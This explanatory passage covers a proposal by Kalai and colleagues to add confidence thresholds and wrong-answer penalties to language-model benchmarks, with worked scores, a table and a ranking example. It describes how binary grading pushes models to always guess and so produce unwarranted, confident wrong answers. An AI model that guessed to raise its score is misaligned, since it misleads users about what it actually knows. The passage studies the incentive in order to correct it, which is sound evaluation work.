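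Under this binary grading, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing. A model trained or selected for its score should therefore always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

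p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, binary grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

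Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another gets 60 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 35. Binary grading gives them 70 and 60 points. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, they get −20 and 45.

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because a model's best choice between answering and abstaining depends on it. Evaluators could also raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often.

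Penalties do little about misconceptions, since a model that is 90% sure of a popular falsehood will still state it at t = 0.75. They also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer scores 1 point less than it should under binary grading, but 4 points less with a penalty of 3.

The proposal had apparently not become standard practice by May 2026, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) still argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing. They now call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and suggest making open-rubric versions of existing tests, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.
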